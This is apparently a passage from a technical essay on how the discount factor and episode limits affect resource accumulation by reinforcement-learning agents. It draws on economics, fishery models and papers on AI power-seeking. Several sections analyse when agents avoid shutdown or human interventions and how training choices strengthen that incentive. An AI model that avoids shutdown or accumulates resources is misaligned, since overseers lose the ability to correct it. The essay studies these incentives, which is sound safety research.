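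Patience also looks like a disadvantage until about step 255, because the agent with γ = 0.999 consumes less than the agent with γ = 0.99 up to that point. At the first step, it consumes 0.1 units and the other agent consumes 1 unit.

### Consumption postponed for ever

The last column of the table shows a problem with linear reward, where each unit consumed is worth the same however much the agent consumes. With A = 1.05 and γ = 0.99, a unit saved for one step is worth 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, in present terms, so saving is always better than consuming. An agent with 100 units gets a return of 694 if it waits 50 steps and then consumes everything, and about 4,800 if it waits 100 steps.

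When γA is above 1, any plan that ends in consumption is worse than the same plan with one more step of waiting. But an agent that waits forever consumes nothing and gets a return of zero, the worst possible result, so there is no optimal policy. The agent in this case accumulates without limit. This depends on a stock that can grow forever and a reward that never diminishes, so it is not a prediction about patient agents in general.

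A designer can easily build this problem into an environment by accident. *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2022) describes a standard savings problem as a Markov decision process, with a bank balance that earns interest, a regular income and a reward equal to consumption. If γ times one plus the interest rate is above 1, nothing in that setup stops the agent from saving for ever. A moderately curved reward doesn't always fix this. With the square root of consumption as the reward and 5% growth, the Euler equation gives 1−1.05γ² as the share of wealth that the agent consumes at each step. This share falls to zero at γ = 0.976, and above that value there is again no optimum.

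Turner and colleagues avoid the problem because they assume a finite number of states, so no stock can grow forever. A designer can also avoid it by capping the inventory, which leaves the threshold for γ unchanged. Suppose the stock can't exceed 1,000 units. With linear reward and γ above 20/21, the agent should save until the stock reaches the cap, then keep about 952 units and consume the other 48 at each step, since the 952 will grow back to 1,000. If γ is below 20/21, it should consume everything at once.

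### Leaving the fish in the lake

The capped stock is also a simple model of a fishery, in which an agent accumulates by not taking. Cattoni, South and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, explain the classic rule, which Reed proved. The manager chooses a population size s and removes only the fish above it. If the population is below s, nobody should fish until it recovers. The best s satisfies

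$$f'(s) = \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where f gives next season's population from the fish left in the water. The manager should leave fish as long as one more fish left behind adds more than 1/γ fish to the next season's population, which is the wait-or-act rule again.

Under the Beverton–Holt model, a widely used growth function, the best share of the lake's carrying capacity to leave is exactly (√(γr) − 1)/(r − 1), where r is the factor by which a very small population grows per season. Cattoni and colleagues fitted the model to data on 284 fisheries and found a typical r of about 1.5. With that value, a sole owner who starts with an untouched lake should do the following, with amounts given as percentages of carrying capacity.

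| γ per season | Left in the water | Catch in the first season | Catch in each later season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 95 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 81 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 68 | 9.4 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 56 | 10.1 |

The patient owner catches less at first and more later. At γ = 0.99, its total catch is behind that of the owner with γ = 0.7 for five seasons and slightly ahead by the sixth. Patience can therefore appear to reduce or increase resource gathering, depending only on when the researcher stops counting the catch. But the stock left in the water rises with γ at whatever point the researcher measures it.

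*Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) proves that heavier discounting lowers the population size at which harvesting should begin, even when the population fluctuates randomly. Larger fluctuations raise that size. In *Health factors that influence sustainable behaviour in a single-player resource management game*, people played a harvesting game in which the resource could hold at most 60 points. The optimal policy was to harvest nothing at 51 or below and to harvest down to 51 otherwise.

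At the other extreme, a sufficiently impatient owner should destroy the resource. Colin Clark showed in 1973 that this can be the most profitable policy even for a private owner with no rivals, so overexploitation doesn't require a tragedy of the commons. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes Clark's condition that the discount rate must exceed twice the population's maximum reproductive potential. Clark's example was the blue whale, for which Struben uses a potential of about 10% per year, so the owner's discount rate would have to be above 20% per year. With one step per year, this corresponds to γ below about 0.83.

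The factor of two is specific to Clark's setup. In the Beverton–Holt example, extinction becomes optimal once the discount rate exceeds the growth rate itself, which happens when γ falls below 2/3. Costs probably explain part of the difference, because the last few whales are expensive to find. Olson and Roy (1994) proved in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Non-Concave Production* that if a larger stock raises the return from harvesting strongly enough, conservation can be optimal even when the discount rate is above the growth rate at every stock level.

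A patient agent may still exhaust a resource that starts out scarce. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered a species that can't survive below some minimum population. If the initial stock is small enough, harvesting it to extinction is optimal at any discount rate. This makes sense, since conserving a stock that will die out anyway brings no lasting return.

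Olson and Roy also computed an example in which a small change in patience changes which stocks the agent should conserve. At a discount rate of 10% (γ = 0.91), the agent should let small stocks recover before harvesting them, and extinction is never optimal. At 45% (γ = 0.69), it should harvest small stocks to extinction and conserve large ones. At 47% (γ = 0.68), it should conserve only stocks of intermediate size and harvest small and large ones to extinction. So a sweep over γ in an environment like this would give different results for different starting stocks, and an average over random starts could hide those differences.

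### Sharing with a useful partner

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents accumulate resources to the detriment of others. *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) gives an example where patience has the opposite effect. It models two animals based on vampire bats, which share blood with roost-mates that failed to feed. At each step, one animal is picked at random to gather food. If it is healthy, it brings back one unit and either splits it equally or keeps more than half. An animal that gets less than half a unit becomes exhausted and can't gather anything when its turn comes. Each animal cares only about its own food.

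In the version where selfishness is most tempting, the selfish option is to keep the whole unit. If both animals always share, each gets half a unit per step, for a return of 0.5/(1−γ). An animal that keeps everything gets 1 unit now and has a 1/2 chance of being picked again and getting another. Otherwise, the exhausted partner brings back nothing and both starve from then on, so the return from keeping everything is 1/(1−γ/2). Sharing is better if γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 5 for sharing and about 1.8 for keeping everything.

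If the selfish option is instead to keep three quarters of the unit, the threshold falls to 1/2. In both cases the gatherer gives up food now to keep its partner productive, so the partner's health plays much the same role as the machine.

Mazzolini and Celani also find that if one animal does three quarters of the gathering, the threshold in the keep-everything version rises to 0.8, because the partner contributes less. Sharing is never the better choice, at any γ, if food is so scarce that half of it can't keep the partner healthy, or so plentiful that the partner can live on what a selfish gatherer leaves. In the model, neither animal can drive the other off or take over its turns. An agent that could might find that getting rid of its partner was better in the long term, and the conjecture about harm to others seems more plausible in such a world. Still, the result shows that patience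 alone need not lead an agent to harm others.

### What should rise with γ

Under a fixed reward, an agent with a higher γ invests more in stocks that increase what it can obtain later, such as machines, growing capital, fish left to breed or a healthy partner. It doesn't necessarily take more from a common pool, and may take less. Patience also gives it no reason to hold a stock that produces nothing.

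How accumulation rises with γ depends on the investments available. With one machine, it jumps once, at γ = 20/21. Suppose instead that the agent can buy several machines for 20 units each, and that each one produces half as much as the one before. The agent should buy the second machine above γ = 0.976, the third above 0.988 and the fourth above 0.994. With many investments of different quality, these steps would look like a smooth slope.

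In the one-machine case, a sweep over γ that counts machines could easily miss the single threshold at which buying becomes worthwhile. The highest price at which the agent should buy, however, rises smoothly with γ. It is γ/(1−γ), or 9 units at γ = 0.9, 19 at γ = 0.95, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. An experimenter who varies the price as well as γ could therefore compare the price at which each trained agent stops buying with an exact prediction.

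## How finite episodes and time limits change the prediction

An investment yields reward over time, and the end of an episode cuts off any reward that would have come later. The best plan therefore depends on how many steps remain as well as on γ. In training, the prediction also depends on whether the learning algorithm treats the end of an episode as the end of the task or only as an interruption.

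### An end date for the machine and the stock

The machine of the previous section costs 20 units and produces 1 unit at every later step. If m steps follow the purchase, its output is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^m = \frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^m)}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 1 this sum is m, so the machine is worth buying only if at least 21 steps follow. A lower γ raises that minimum, because discounted output takes longer to add up to more than 20. The minimum is 23 steps at γ = 0.99 and 44 at γ = 0.96. It keeps rising as γ falls toward 20/21, the threshold for endless episodes, and reaches 90 steps at γ = 0.953. At γ = 0.9, which is below the threshold, the machine is never worth buying, even in an endless episode.

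A patient agent should therefore buy the machine only early in an episode. In a 50-step episode, an agent with γ = 0.999 should buy the machine at step 10 but consume its 20 units instead at step 40. The forager's basket needs more time than the machine to be worthwhile, because the forager spends the first 20 steps chopping. The forager should make the basket only if at least 41 steps remain at γ = 1, or 46 at γ = 0.99.

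With a growing stock and logarithmic reward, consumption still changes by a factor γA per step, but the agent should now leave nothing over. A unit consumed j steps from now uses up only 1/Aʲ units of today's stock, since the rest is growth. Consumption j steps ahead therefore uses up γʲ times as much of today's stock as consumption now. With N steps left, counting the current one, the agent should consume a share

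$$c = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^N}$$

of its stock, which becomes 1/N at γ = 1.

| γ | Share consumed with 10 steps left | Share consumed with 100 steps left | Share consumed with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.4% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 10.5% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | Undefined |

Consumption depends more on whichever is shorter, the discount horizon 1/(1−γ) or the number of steps left. With 10 steps left, an agent with γ = 0.99 consumes nearly the same share as an undiscounted one. With 100 steps left, an agent with γ = 0.9 behaves almost as if the episode had no end. When the two horizons are equal, the agent consumes over one and a half times the share that either would imply alone.

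If whatever the agent leaves unconsumed grows by 5% per step, the stock rises only while the agent consumes less than 1/21 of it per step. This condition is equivalent to the one for buying the machine, so the stock rises at the steps where the machine is worth buying.

| γ | Steps the machine needs after purchase | Largest stock | When the stock is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never pays | 100 | Step 0 |
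| 0.96 | 44 | 133 | Step 56 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 643 | Step 77 |
| 1 | 21 | 991 | Step 80 |

In an episode of 21 steps or fewer, no γ makes the stock grow at all.

An end date also stops the agent from postponing consumption forever. With linear reward and γ above 20/21, the best plan for a 100-step episode is to consume nothing for 99 steps and then consume everything, about 12,500 units, at the last step. The threshold for γ stays at 20/21 however short the episode is, because the agent can spend its savings one step later. It can't recover what it spent on the machine, so an end date deters irreversible investments much more than reversible ones.

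### Build up, hold, run down

Economists call the general pattern a turnpike. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the word to Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's work on efficient programmes of capital accumulation. A turnpike is a toll motorway. On a short trip, a driver may as well stay on the minor roads, but on a long one it is worth going out of the way to reach the motorway, following it for most of the distance and leaving it near the destination. Similarly, a planner with a distant end date should first build up the mix of capital that grows fastest, even if it wants a different mix at the end.

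When the best long-run position is a steady state, the plan has a build-up, a long middle phase near that state, and a run-down. Trélat and Zuazua prove this for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. At time t of a horizon T, the distance from the steady state is at most a multiple of

$$e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu (T-t)}$$

where neither the multiple nor ν depends on T. A longer horizon thus lengthens the middle phase but not the build-up or the run-down. If this carries over to an agent's environment, its peak stock should stop rising once the episode length H is long enough. The stock that grows 5% per step has no steady state, so its peak keeps rising with H.

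*Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* (Cass, 1966) established a turnpike property for growth plans over a finite period. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) derived turnpike theorems for a growth model that changes over time, without assuming an optimal path of balanced growth.

The fishery from the previous section is a simple example of this pattern. With γ = 0.99 and ten seasons, the owner should fish the first nine seasons exactly as in the endless task, bringing the stock to its best level in the first season and holding it there. In the tenth, the owner should take all the remaining fish, about 54% of the lake's carrying capacity. The best number of fish to leave depends only on comparing one season with the next, so the end date doesn't affect the catch until the last season.

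*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives the corresponding theorem for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. For each γ below 1 there is a number K such that, with more than K steps left, every optimal action is also optimal in the endless task. Closer to the end, the best action can change from step to step. For the machine, K is the number of steps it needs to break even, which is 23 at γ = 0.99.

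### What the agent holds at the end

The predictions so far assume that whatever the agent holds at the end is worthless. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes an alternative in which the planner must finish with at least a set amount of capital per worker. Piunovskiy's model allows a terminal reward that depends on the final state. Either a required minimum or a terminal reward can limit or prevent the run-down of resources.

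Suppose the agent can sell the machine at the end for 10 units. At γ = 1, buying it then takes 11 remaining steps to be worthwhile, instead of 21. If the agent can sell it for the full 20, buying is worthwhile at any γ above 20/21, even with one step left. If the sale price is γ/(1−γ), or 99 units at γ = 0.99, the incentive to buy is the same as in the endless task at every point in the episode, because the price equals the discounted value of all the output the agent would have collected afterwards.

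A terminal reward for holdings also changes how to interpret a count of resources. When the agent is rewarded for what it holds at the end of an episode, gathering resources is part of its task and no longer accumulation in the strict sense.

### When every path leads to the same end

A time limit affects Turner and colleagues' results for γ = 1 differently. The following argument is an inference from the definitions, not one of their theorems.

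Pardo and colleagues point out that a timeout can be modelled as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. Suppose that every path enters one such state, E, within H steps. Piunovskiy defines a policy's long-run behaviour by the matrix

$$Q^* = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} Q^k$$

where Q contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under that policy. Each row of Q* gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, for one starting state. At most H of the first n steps can fall outside E, and the share H/n shrinks to zero as n grows. Every row therefore has a 1 in the column for E and 0 elsewhere, whatever the policy.

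Every policy therefore has the same long-run average reward and is average-optimal for every reward function. All states also have the same POWER at γ = 1. Theorem 6.13 compares sets of long-run patterns, but there is only one pattern here. Corollary 6.14, on avoiding shutdown, requires a second place where the agent can settle, and there isn't one. The same is true when the episode ends at a random time, provided the agent is certain to reach E eventually.

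The effect also appears below γ = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every path reaches E within n steps, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1−γⁿ. With n = 100, that limit is about 0.1 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. But POWER is a per-step average, so even when the difference is small, the incentive can be strong. An agent that maximises total undiscounted reward over 100 steps still has an incentive to acquire the machine.

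Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every γ and can still apply when one option contains a step-by-step copy of another. But each state now has to include the time, so the shuffled reward functions include many that reward being in a room at step 5 but not at step 6. Few real tasks have rewards like that, so claims about "most reward functions" are less informative.

The γ = 1 theorems can still help predict behavior in a long episode if we apply them to the same environment without the time limit. Piunovskiy proves that early decisions in a long undiscounted episode must be average-optimal if, as the episode gets longer, the reward added by one extra step approaches the same amount from every state. Permanent shutdown usually breaks this condition, because a deactivated agent gains less from the extra step than an active one.

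If an agent earns d less reward per step after shutdown than it would by staying active, then shutting down with N steps left loses it about dN in undiscounted reward. For large enough N, this loss exceeds any fixed gain from shutting down. An undiscounted agent should therefore avoid shutdown early in a long enough episode whenever staying active has the higher average reward. The length required depends on the reward function, and any fixed episode length H is too short for some reward functions.

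### Agents that can see the clock

The best plan in a finite episode depends on how much time remains. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, set the value of every state to zero at the end of the episode, step H, and work backwards from there, so the optimal action in a state can change with the step. They treat the optimal policy as independent of time only when the horizon is infinite and the environment's rules don't change.

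Many agents can't observe how much time is left in an episode. Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a time limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the environment, one for each step. An agent that doesn't know which copy it is in gets conflicting training signals about the same state, because the state is worth a lot early on and little at the end. They propose *time-awareness*, which means adding the remaining time to the agent's observations.

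In the paper's simplest example, an agent can stay in place for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump at the last step. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn this, but the best option for an agent that doesn't is never to jump.

They then compared the two kinds of agent on 19 simulated robot tasks, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, with ten random seeds per task. At γ = 0.99, the time-unaware agents often kept pace at first and then levelled off, because agents reach the time limit more often as they improve. At γ = 1, their performance often collapsed. On a one-legged robot with 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. With γ = 1, the time-unaware agent learned to stand still and collect the small reward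 for staying upright.

When the robot throws itself forward at the end of an episode, it is running down an asset in the economists' sense, because it gives up balance that is about to become worthless. A forager that knows how much time is left should likewise stop chopping near the end, while one that doesn't has to settle on some average of the early and late plans.

We can estimate that average from another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a small grid world with a limit of 3 steps. The unaware agent's updates there include the value of the next state two thirds of the time and zero the rest of the time. With a limit of T steps, the share becomes 1−1/T, so the agent learns roughly as if its discount factor were γ(1−1/T). With T = 50, the effective horizon is 34 steps at γ = 0.99 and 48 steps at γ = 0.999, instead of 100 and 1,000. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore lengthens the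 horizon by less than half, instead of tenfold.

This estimate assumes that the agent meets each state equally often at every stage of the episode. Pardo and colleagues stress that the perceived risk of ending depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent always leaves the starting state at once, episodes never end there. Accumulation makes the assumption less realistic, because a large stock takes time to build and so mostly appears late in the episode, shortly before the rewards stop. Training could therefore teach an agent that is unaware of the remaining time that large stocks in particular are worth little.

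### When the limit is only a convenience

If resets serve only to vary the agent's experience, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the time limit, so that the value of a state combines the rewards up to the limit with the value of the last state:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T)\right]$$

*Partial-episode bootstrapping* adds an estimate of the rewards after a time limit to the rewards earned before it. The estimate plays the same role as the sale price in the machine example. At γ = 0.99 with 10 steps left, the machine's output before the reset is worth 9.5 units, and the estimate adds 89.5 for the output after it. The total is 99, as in the endless task, so a short episode doesn't by itself make an agent short-sighted. But nine tenths of the incentive to buy the machine comes from the estimate, so the estimate has to be accurate.

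The 3-step grid world compares the three treatments directly. It has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, and each move gives a reward of -1.

| Agent | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| Standard (the limit counts as termination, no clock) | Head for the nearest goal, even if it can't arrive in time |
| Time-aware | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
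| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The bootstrapping agent learns a plan that takes longer than any episode it has experienced. It can do this because each episode starts in a random place. The agent learns the value of the cells next to the goal from episodes that start there, and uses those estimates to learn the value of cells further away. Pardo and colleagues therefore advise randomising the starting states. For the forager, that would mean starting some episodes with a pile of wood or a finished basket.

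Pardo and colleagues' robot experiments support the same conclusion. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, the one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In another task, an agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. It trained on 50-step episodes, long enough to reach about one target, but far outperformed the standard agent when tested over 1,000 steps. The cube task is more relevant here because its episodes were shorter than the effective horizon of 100 steps, while the robot's were twice that length. Neither task involves building up a stock, so these results show that bootstrapping extends the horizon but not that agents then invest.

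*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) found similar gains with a different algorithm, TD3. The gains were largest for the two simulated walkers that most easily reach the 1,000-step limit.

An experimenter can also leave out the estimate and keep recording rewards past the limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a formula for how far to go. If r_max is the largest possible reward and τ is the largest acceptable error in the return, the recording has to continue for

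$$\frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln\gamma}$$

extra steps. For an error of 1% of the largest possible return, the extra steps have to cover 99% of the total weight, which takes thousands of steps at γ = 0.999. This is why bootstrapping is attractive at long horizons.

### The cost of mislabelling an ending

If the code records a truncation as a termination, it changes the agent's objective without changing any reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates this effect in a robot whose episode ends when a human expert stops it. When the code recorded these stops as terminations, the robot learned to avoid them, even though the added training reward was always zero, and its success rate collapsed. It avoided them only because being stopped cut off the rewards it would otherwise have earned. The remedy was to record the stops as truncations and keep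 using the value of the next state.

How the code labels a stop matters for Turner and colleagues' claims about shutdown. An agent has a reason to avoid a stop treated as an absorbing end, but recording the stop as a truncation largely removes that reason. An experiment could therefore find more or less shutdown avoidance at the same γ and H, depending only on that label.

A time limit is easy to mislabel as a termination. Towers and colleagues note that OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of their library, did not clearly separate termination from truncation, so older results need careful reading. Their library applies a time limit to environments by default and reports reaching it as a truncation.

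Another possible mistake is to bootstrap from the wrong state. Training code often stores episodes end to end, so the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the first state of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast training code for graphics processors, warns against using that value and requires a separately supplied one. If the code used the next episode's value, the forager would get the value of a fresh start at every reset, whatever it was carrying. Its wood would add nothing at the end of an episode, so its incentive to chop would be the same as under a termination.

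Limits on the number of turns a language-model agent may take raise the same question of whether the limit belongs to the task.

### Stocks that survive a reset

A reset normally destroys whatever the agent has built. In some environments, though, the next episode could start from the state where the last one ended, with the same inventory or the same fish in the lake. The optimal behavior for a time-aware agent then depends on how the algorithm treats the boundary between episodes.

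| | End counts as termination | Algorithm bootstraps at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything resets | Run the stock down before the end | Keep investing, although the reset destroys the stock |
| Stock carries over | Run the stock down and start the next episode with nothing | Keep investing, and use the stock in the next episode |

Suppose the episodes in the lake example last ten seasons, γ is 0.99 and the fish carry over from one episode to the next. An owner for whom each episode ends in termination catches 191% of the lake's carrying capacity in the first episode and nothing afterwards, because it has emptied the lake. An owner that bootstraps at the time limit catches 147% in the first episode and 101% in the second, so it is ahead after two episodes. Someone who looked only at the first episode would conclude that the owner that emptied the lake had learned the task better.

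Carry-over affects the incentive only if the stock survives into the next episode and its later value reaches earlier decisions. Standard training code, such as *rl-triton*, stops credit for rewards from passing directly between episodes, so the later value can reach those decisions only by bootstrapping from the state that carries over.

Pardo and colleagues mention White's 2017 alternative, which joins the episodes into one continuing task and lets the discount factor vary at the boundaries between them. If the boundary factor is 0, the agent should run down its stock as it would before a termination. If it equals γ, the agent should invest as it would in an endless task. But if the environment fully resets between episodes, the boundary factor doesn't affect accumulation, because the agent can't influence the next episode's starting state.

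## Why a trained agent may not follow the optimal pattern

The thresholds and stock levels in the previous sections apply to an agent that follows the best plan for its reward function and γ, which training does not guarantee. The trained agent may pursue something other than the reward the designer specified, or it may pursue that reward badly. γ affects both problems.

### Retargetable decision-makers

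Thorstad doubted that shuffled reward functions reveal much about an agent that acts on the values it has. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a condition under which they do, without assuming that the agent is optimal. They treat whatever produces the agent's behaviour as a function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The function is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if shuffling can turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different shuffles do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least n/(n+1) of the settings that favour either set favour B.

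In their main example, Pac-Man can turn towards a ghost and die, or turn the other way and reach a cherry or an apple. This has the same structure as the earlier choice between shutdown, the workshop and the garden. If he prefers death, swapping its utility with that of either fruit changes his choice, so n is 2 and he survives under at least two thirds of the settings. He doesn't need to maximise utility for this, since a Pac-Man that picks one of the three outcomes at random also tends to survive. But a Pac-Man that walks into the ghost whatever its setting can't be retargeted.

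Learning algorithms differ in how retargetable they are. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms to collect keys and treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room. Rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns, so it isn't retargetable away from the room. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it still learns to stay in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would make it learn to fetch the sword instead.

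Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In their view, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 posed little danger because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions that power-seeking requires.

The discount factor γ can determine whether a training process meets the condition for retargetability, even though γ does not appear in that condition. At γ = 0.5, moving a reward to a place 20 steps away hardly changes what the forager learns, because a reward that far away is discounted to almost nothing. If learning breaks down at γ = 0.999, moving the reward may not change what the forager learns there either. The tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe could therefore be weak at both ends of a horizon sweep.

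### Goals that fit the training data

An agent could have learned any of many goals that produce the same behaviour during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call these the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's training behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

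Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent is in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down and gives it the reward of the shutdown state once. Every other action keeps it running. The training data don't constrain the rewards of these unfamiliar states, so shuffling them in any way gives another training-compatible goal.

Their proof uses *recurrent states*, which an agent can keep returning to for as long as it likes. For an agent that heads for such a state and keeps revisiting it, the expected discounted number of visits is

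$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t = s_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

where the indicator is 1 whenever the agent is in the recurrent state and 0 otherwise. Take a goal for which shutdown is optimal, and suppose V is above 1. The shutdown reward must then be larger than the reward of the recurrent state, since collecting the latter V times was still not enough to beat it. Now swap the two rewards. The agent can collect the larger reward V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

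For example, suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach a room where it can then stay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in the room has a discounted value V of about 3.9. If shutdown is worth 5 and the room 1 per step, the agent shuts down, because 5 is more than 3.9. If the two rewards are swapped, it stays on, because the room is now worth 19.4 in total and shutdown only 1. At γ = 0.8, V is only 0.67, and swapping the rewards may not make the agent stay on. If shutdown is worth 5 and the room 6 per step, the agent shuts down both before the swap (5 against 4.0) and after it (6 against 3.4).

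If the agent first reaches a state after d steps and can then stay there, V is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). This is above 1 when

$$\gamma^{d-1} + \gamma > 1$$

| Steps to reach the state (d) | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

Each recurrent state that passes this test at the given γ provides a different swap. If n states pass, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals. Suppose the agent can settle in any of three rooms, 1, 10 and 100 steps away. The minimum share of these goals for which it avoids shutdown is then 1/2 for γ below 0.82, 2/3 between 0.82 and 0.97, and 3/4 above 0.97.

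This result links γ directly to behaviour, which most of the results for optimal policies do not. However, n/(n+1) is only a minimum for the share. The true share could already be high at a low γ, so the result doesn't imply that a sweep over γ would show a matching rise.

The proof relies on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar state openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
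- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high enough for at least one recurrent state to pass the test.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept. Training may strongly favour some of the compatible goals over others, so Thorstad's objection to shuffled values applies almost unchanged. The last assumption is also restrictive, because the proof doesn't cover agents that can go back, as a forager that wanders into an unfamiliar valley usually can.

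The thresholds also depend on shutdown giving its reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has shut down stays in the shutdown state and collects its reward at every step. The state's discounted visit count is then 1/(1−γ), which no state that takes longer to reach can match for γ below 1. The swap argument would then fail for every delayed state, although other arguments might still apply. The result also concerns shutdown rather than resources, since a recurrent state can be an empty room.

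### Reward and what a trained policy pursues

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training with policy-gradient methods doesn't generally produce *reward optimizers*, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be one if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise the point, reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will keep optimising reward in unfamiliar situations.

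The same reasoning applies to γ. During training, an action gets credit for a reward k steps later in proportion to γ^k, but the trained policy need not compute a discounted sum. A forager trained at γ = 0.99 may chop wood because it has worked out that baskets are worth the effort, or it may have a habit of chopping whenever it stands beside a tree. Both foragers collect the same amount of wood in the training world, but only the one with the habit would keep chopping in a world without baskets. Krakovna and Kramar's calculation assumes that the agent has learned a goal and also that it discounts that goal with the training γ.

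Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. An agent that searches through predicted futures and adds up discounted rewards does use γ when it acts. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated return also uses γ, but less directly. The objection therefore seems to matter little for an experiment that counts resources in the training environment, but it matters much more for predictions about what the same agent would do elsewhere.

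### Why a shorter horizon can be easier to learn

Even when an agent is trained to maximize the discounted return, γ affects how hard that is to learn. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent planning with a model estimated from data can do better with a shorter horizon than the one it is evaluated on. They explain that the horizon controls complexity, much like the number of parameters in a statistical model. At γ = 0 the best policy depends only on immediate rewards, so mistakes about where actions lead can't affect it. At higher γ those mistakes matter more, so an agent with limited data is more likely to pick the wrong policy.

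Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what lowering γ does in temporal-difference learning, a standard method of estimating values. The method moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the task calls for a discount factor γₑ, but the algorithm uses a lower γ. The size of the correction can be rewritten as

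$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right]$$

Apart from the last term, the bracket is the usual correction at γₑ with a rescaled reward. The last term pulls every value estimate towards zero, exactly as a penalty on V(s)² would. Lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ is therefore equivalent to keeping γₑ and penalising large value estimates with coefficient (γₑ−γ)/(2γ), which is 0.05 when the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.9.

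Amit and colleagues compared discount factors (γ) on 1,000 small random grid worlds. With little data, using a lower γ gave more accurate estimates of the true values at γ = 0.99 than using 0.99 itself. They then trained simulated robots with TD3 for at most 200,000 steps and scored them on undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99. With fewer steps, a lower γ generally did better.

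The penalty from lowering γ is weaker in states that appear less often in the data, and absent in states that never appear. Large stocks take time to build, so states with large stocks are rare early in training. Lowering γ would do least to correct errors there, and a few lucky episodes could lead the agent to overestimate the value of a large stock. Poor learning could therefore also cause an agent to hoard. Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helps less when the data cover the states unevenly, though they didn't study stocks.

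### Noise, small differences and postponed investment

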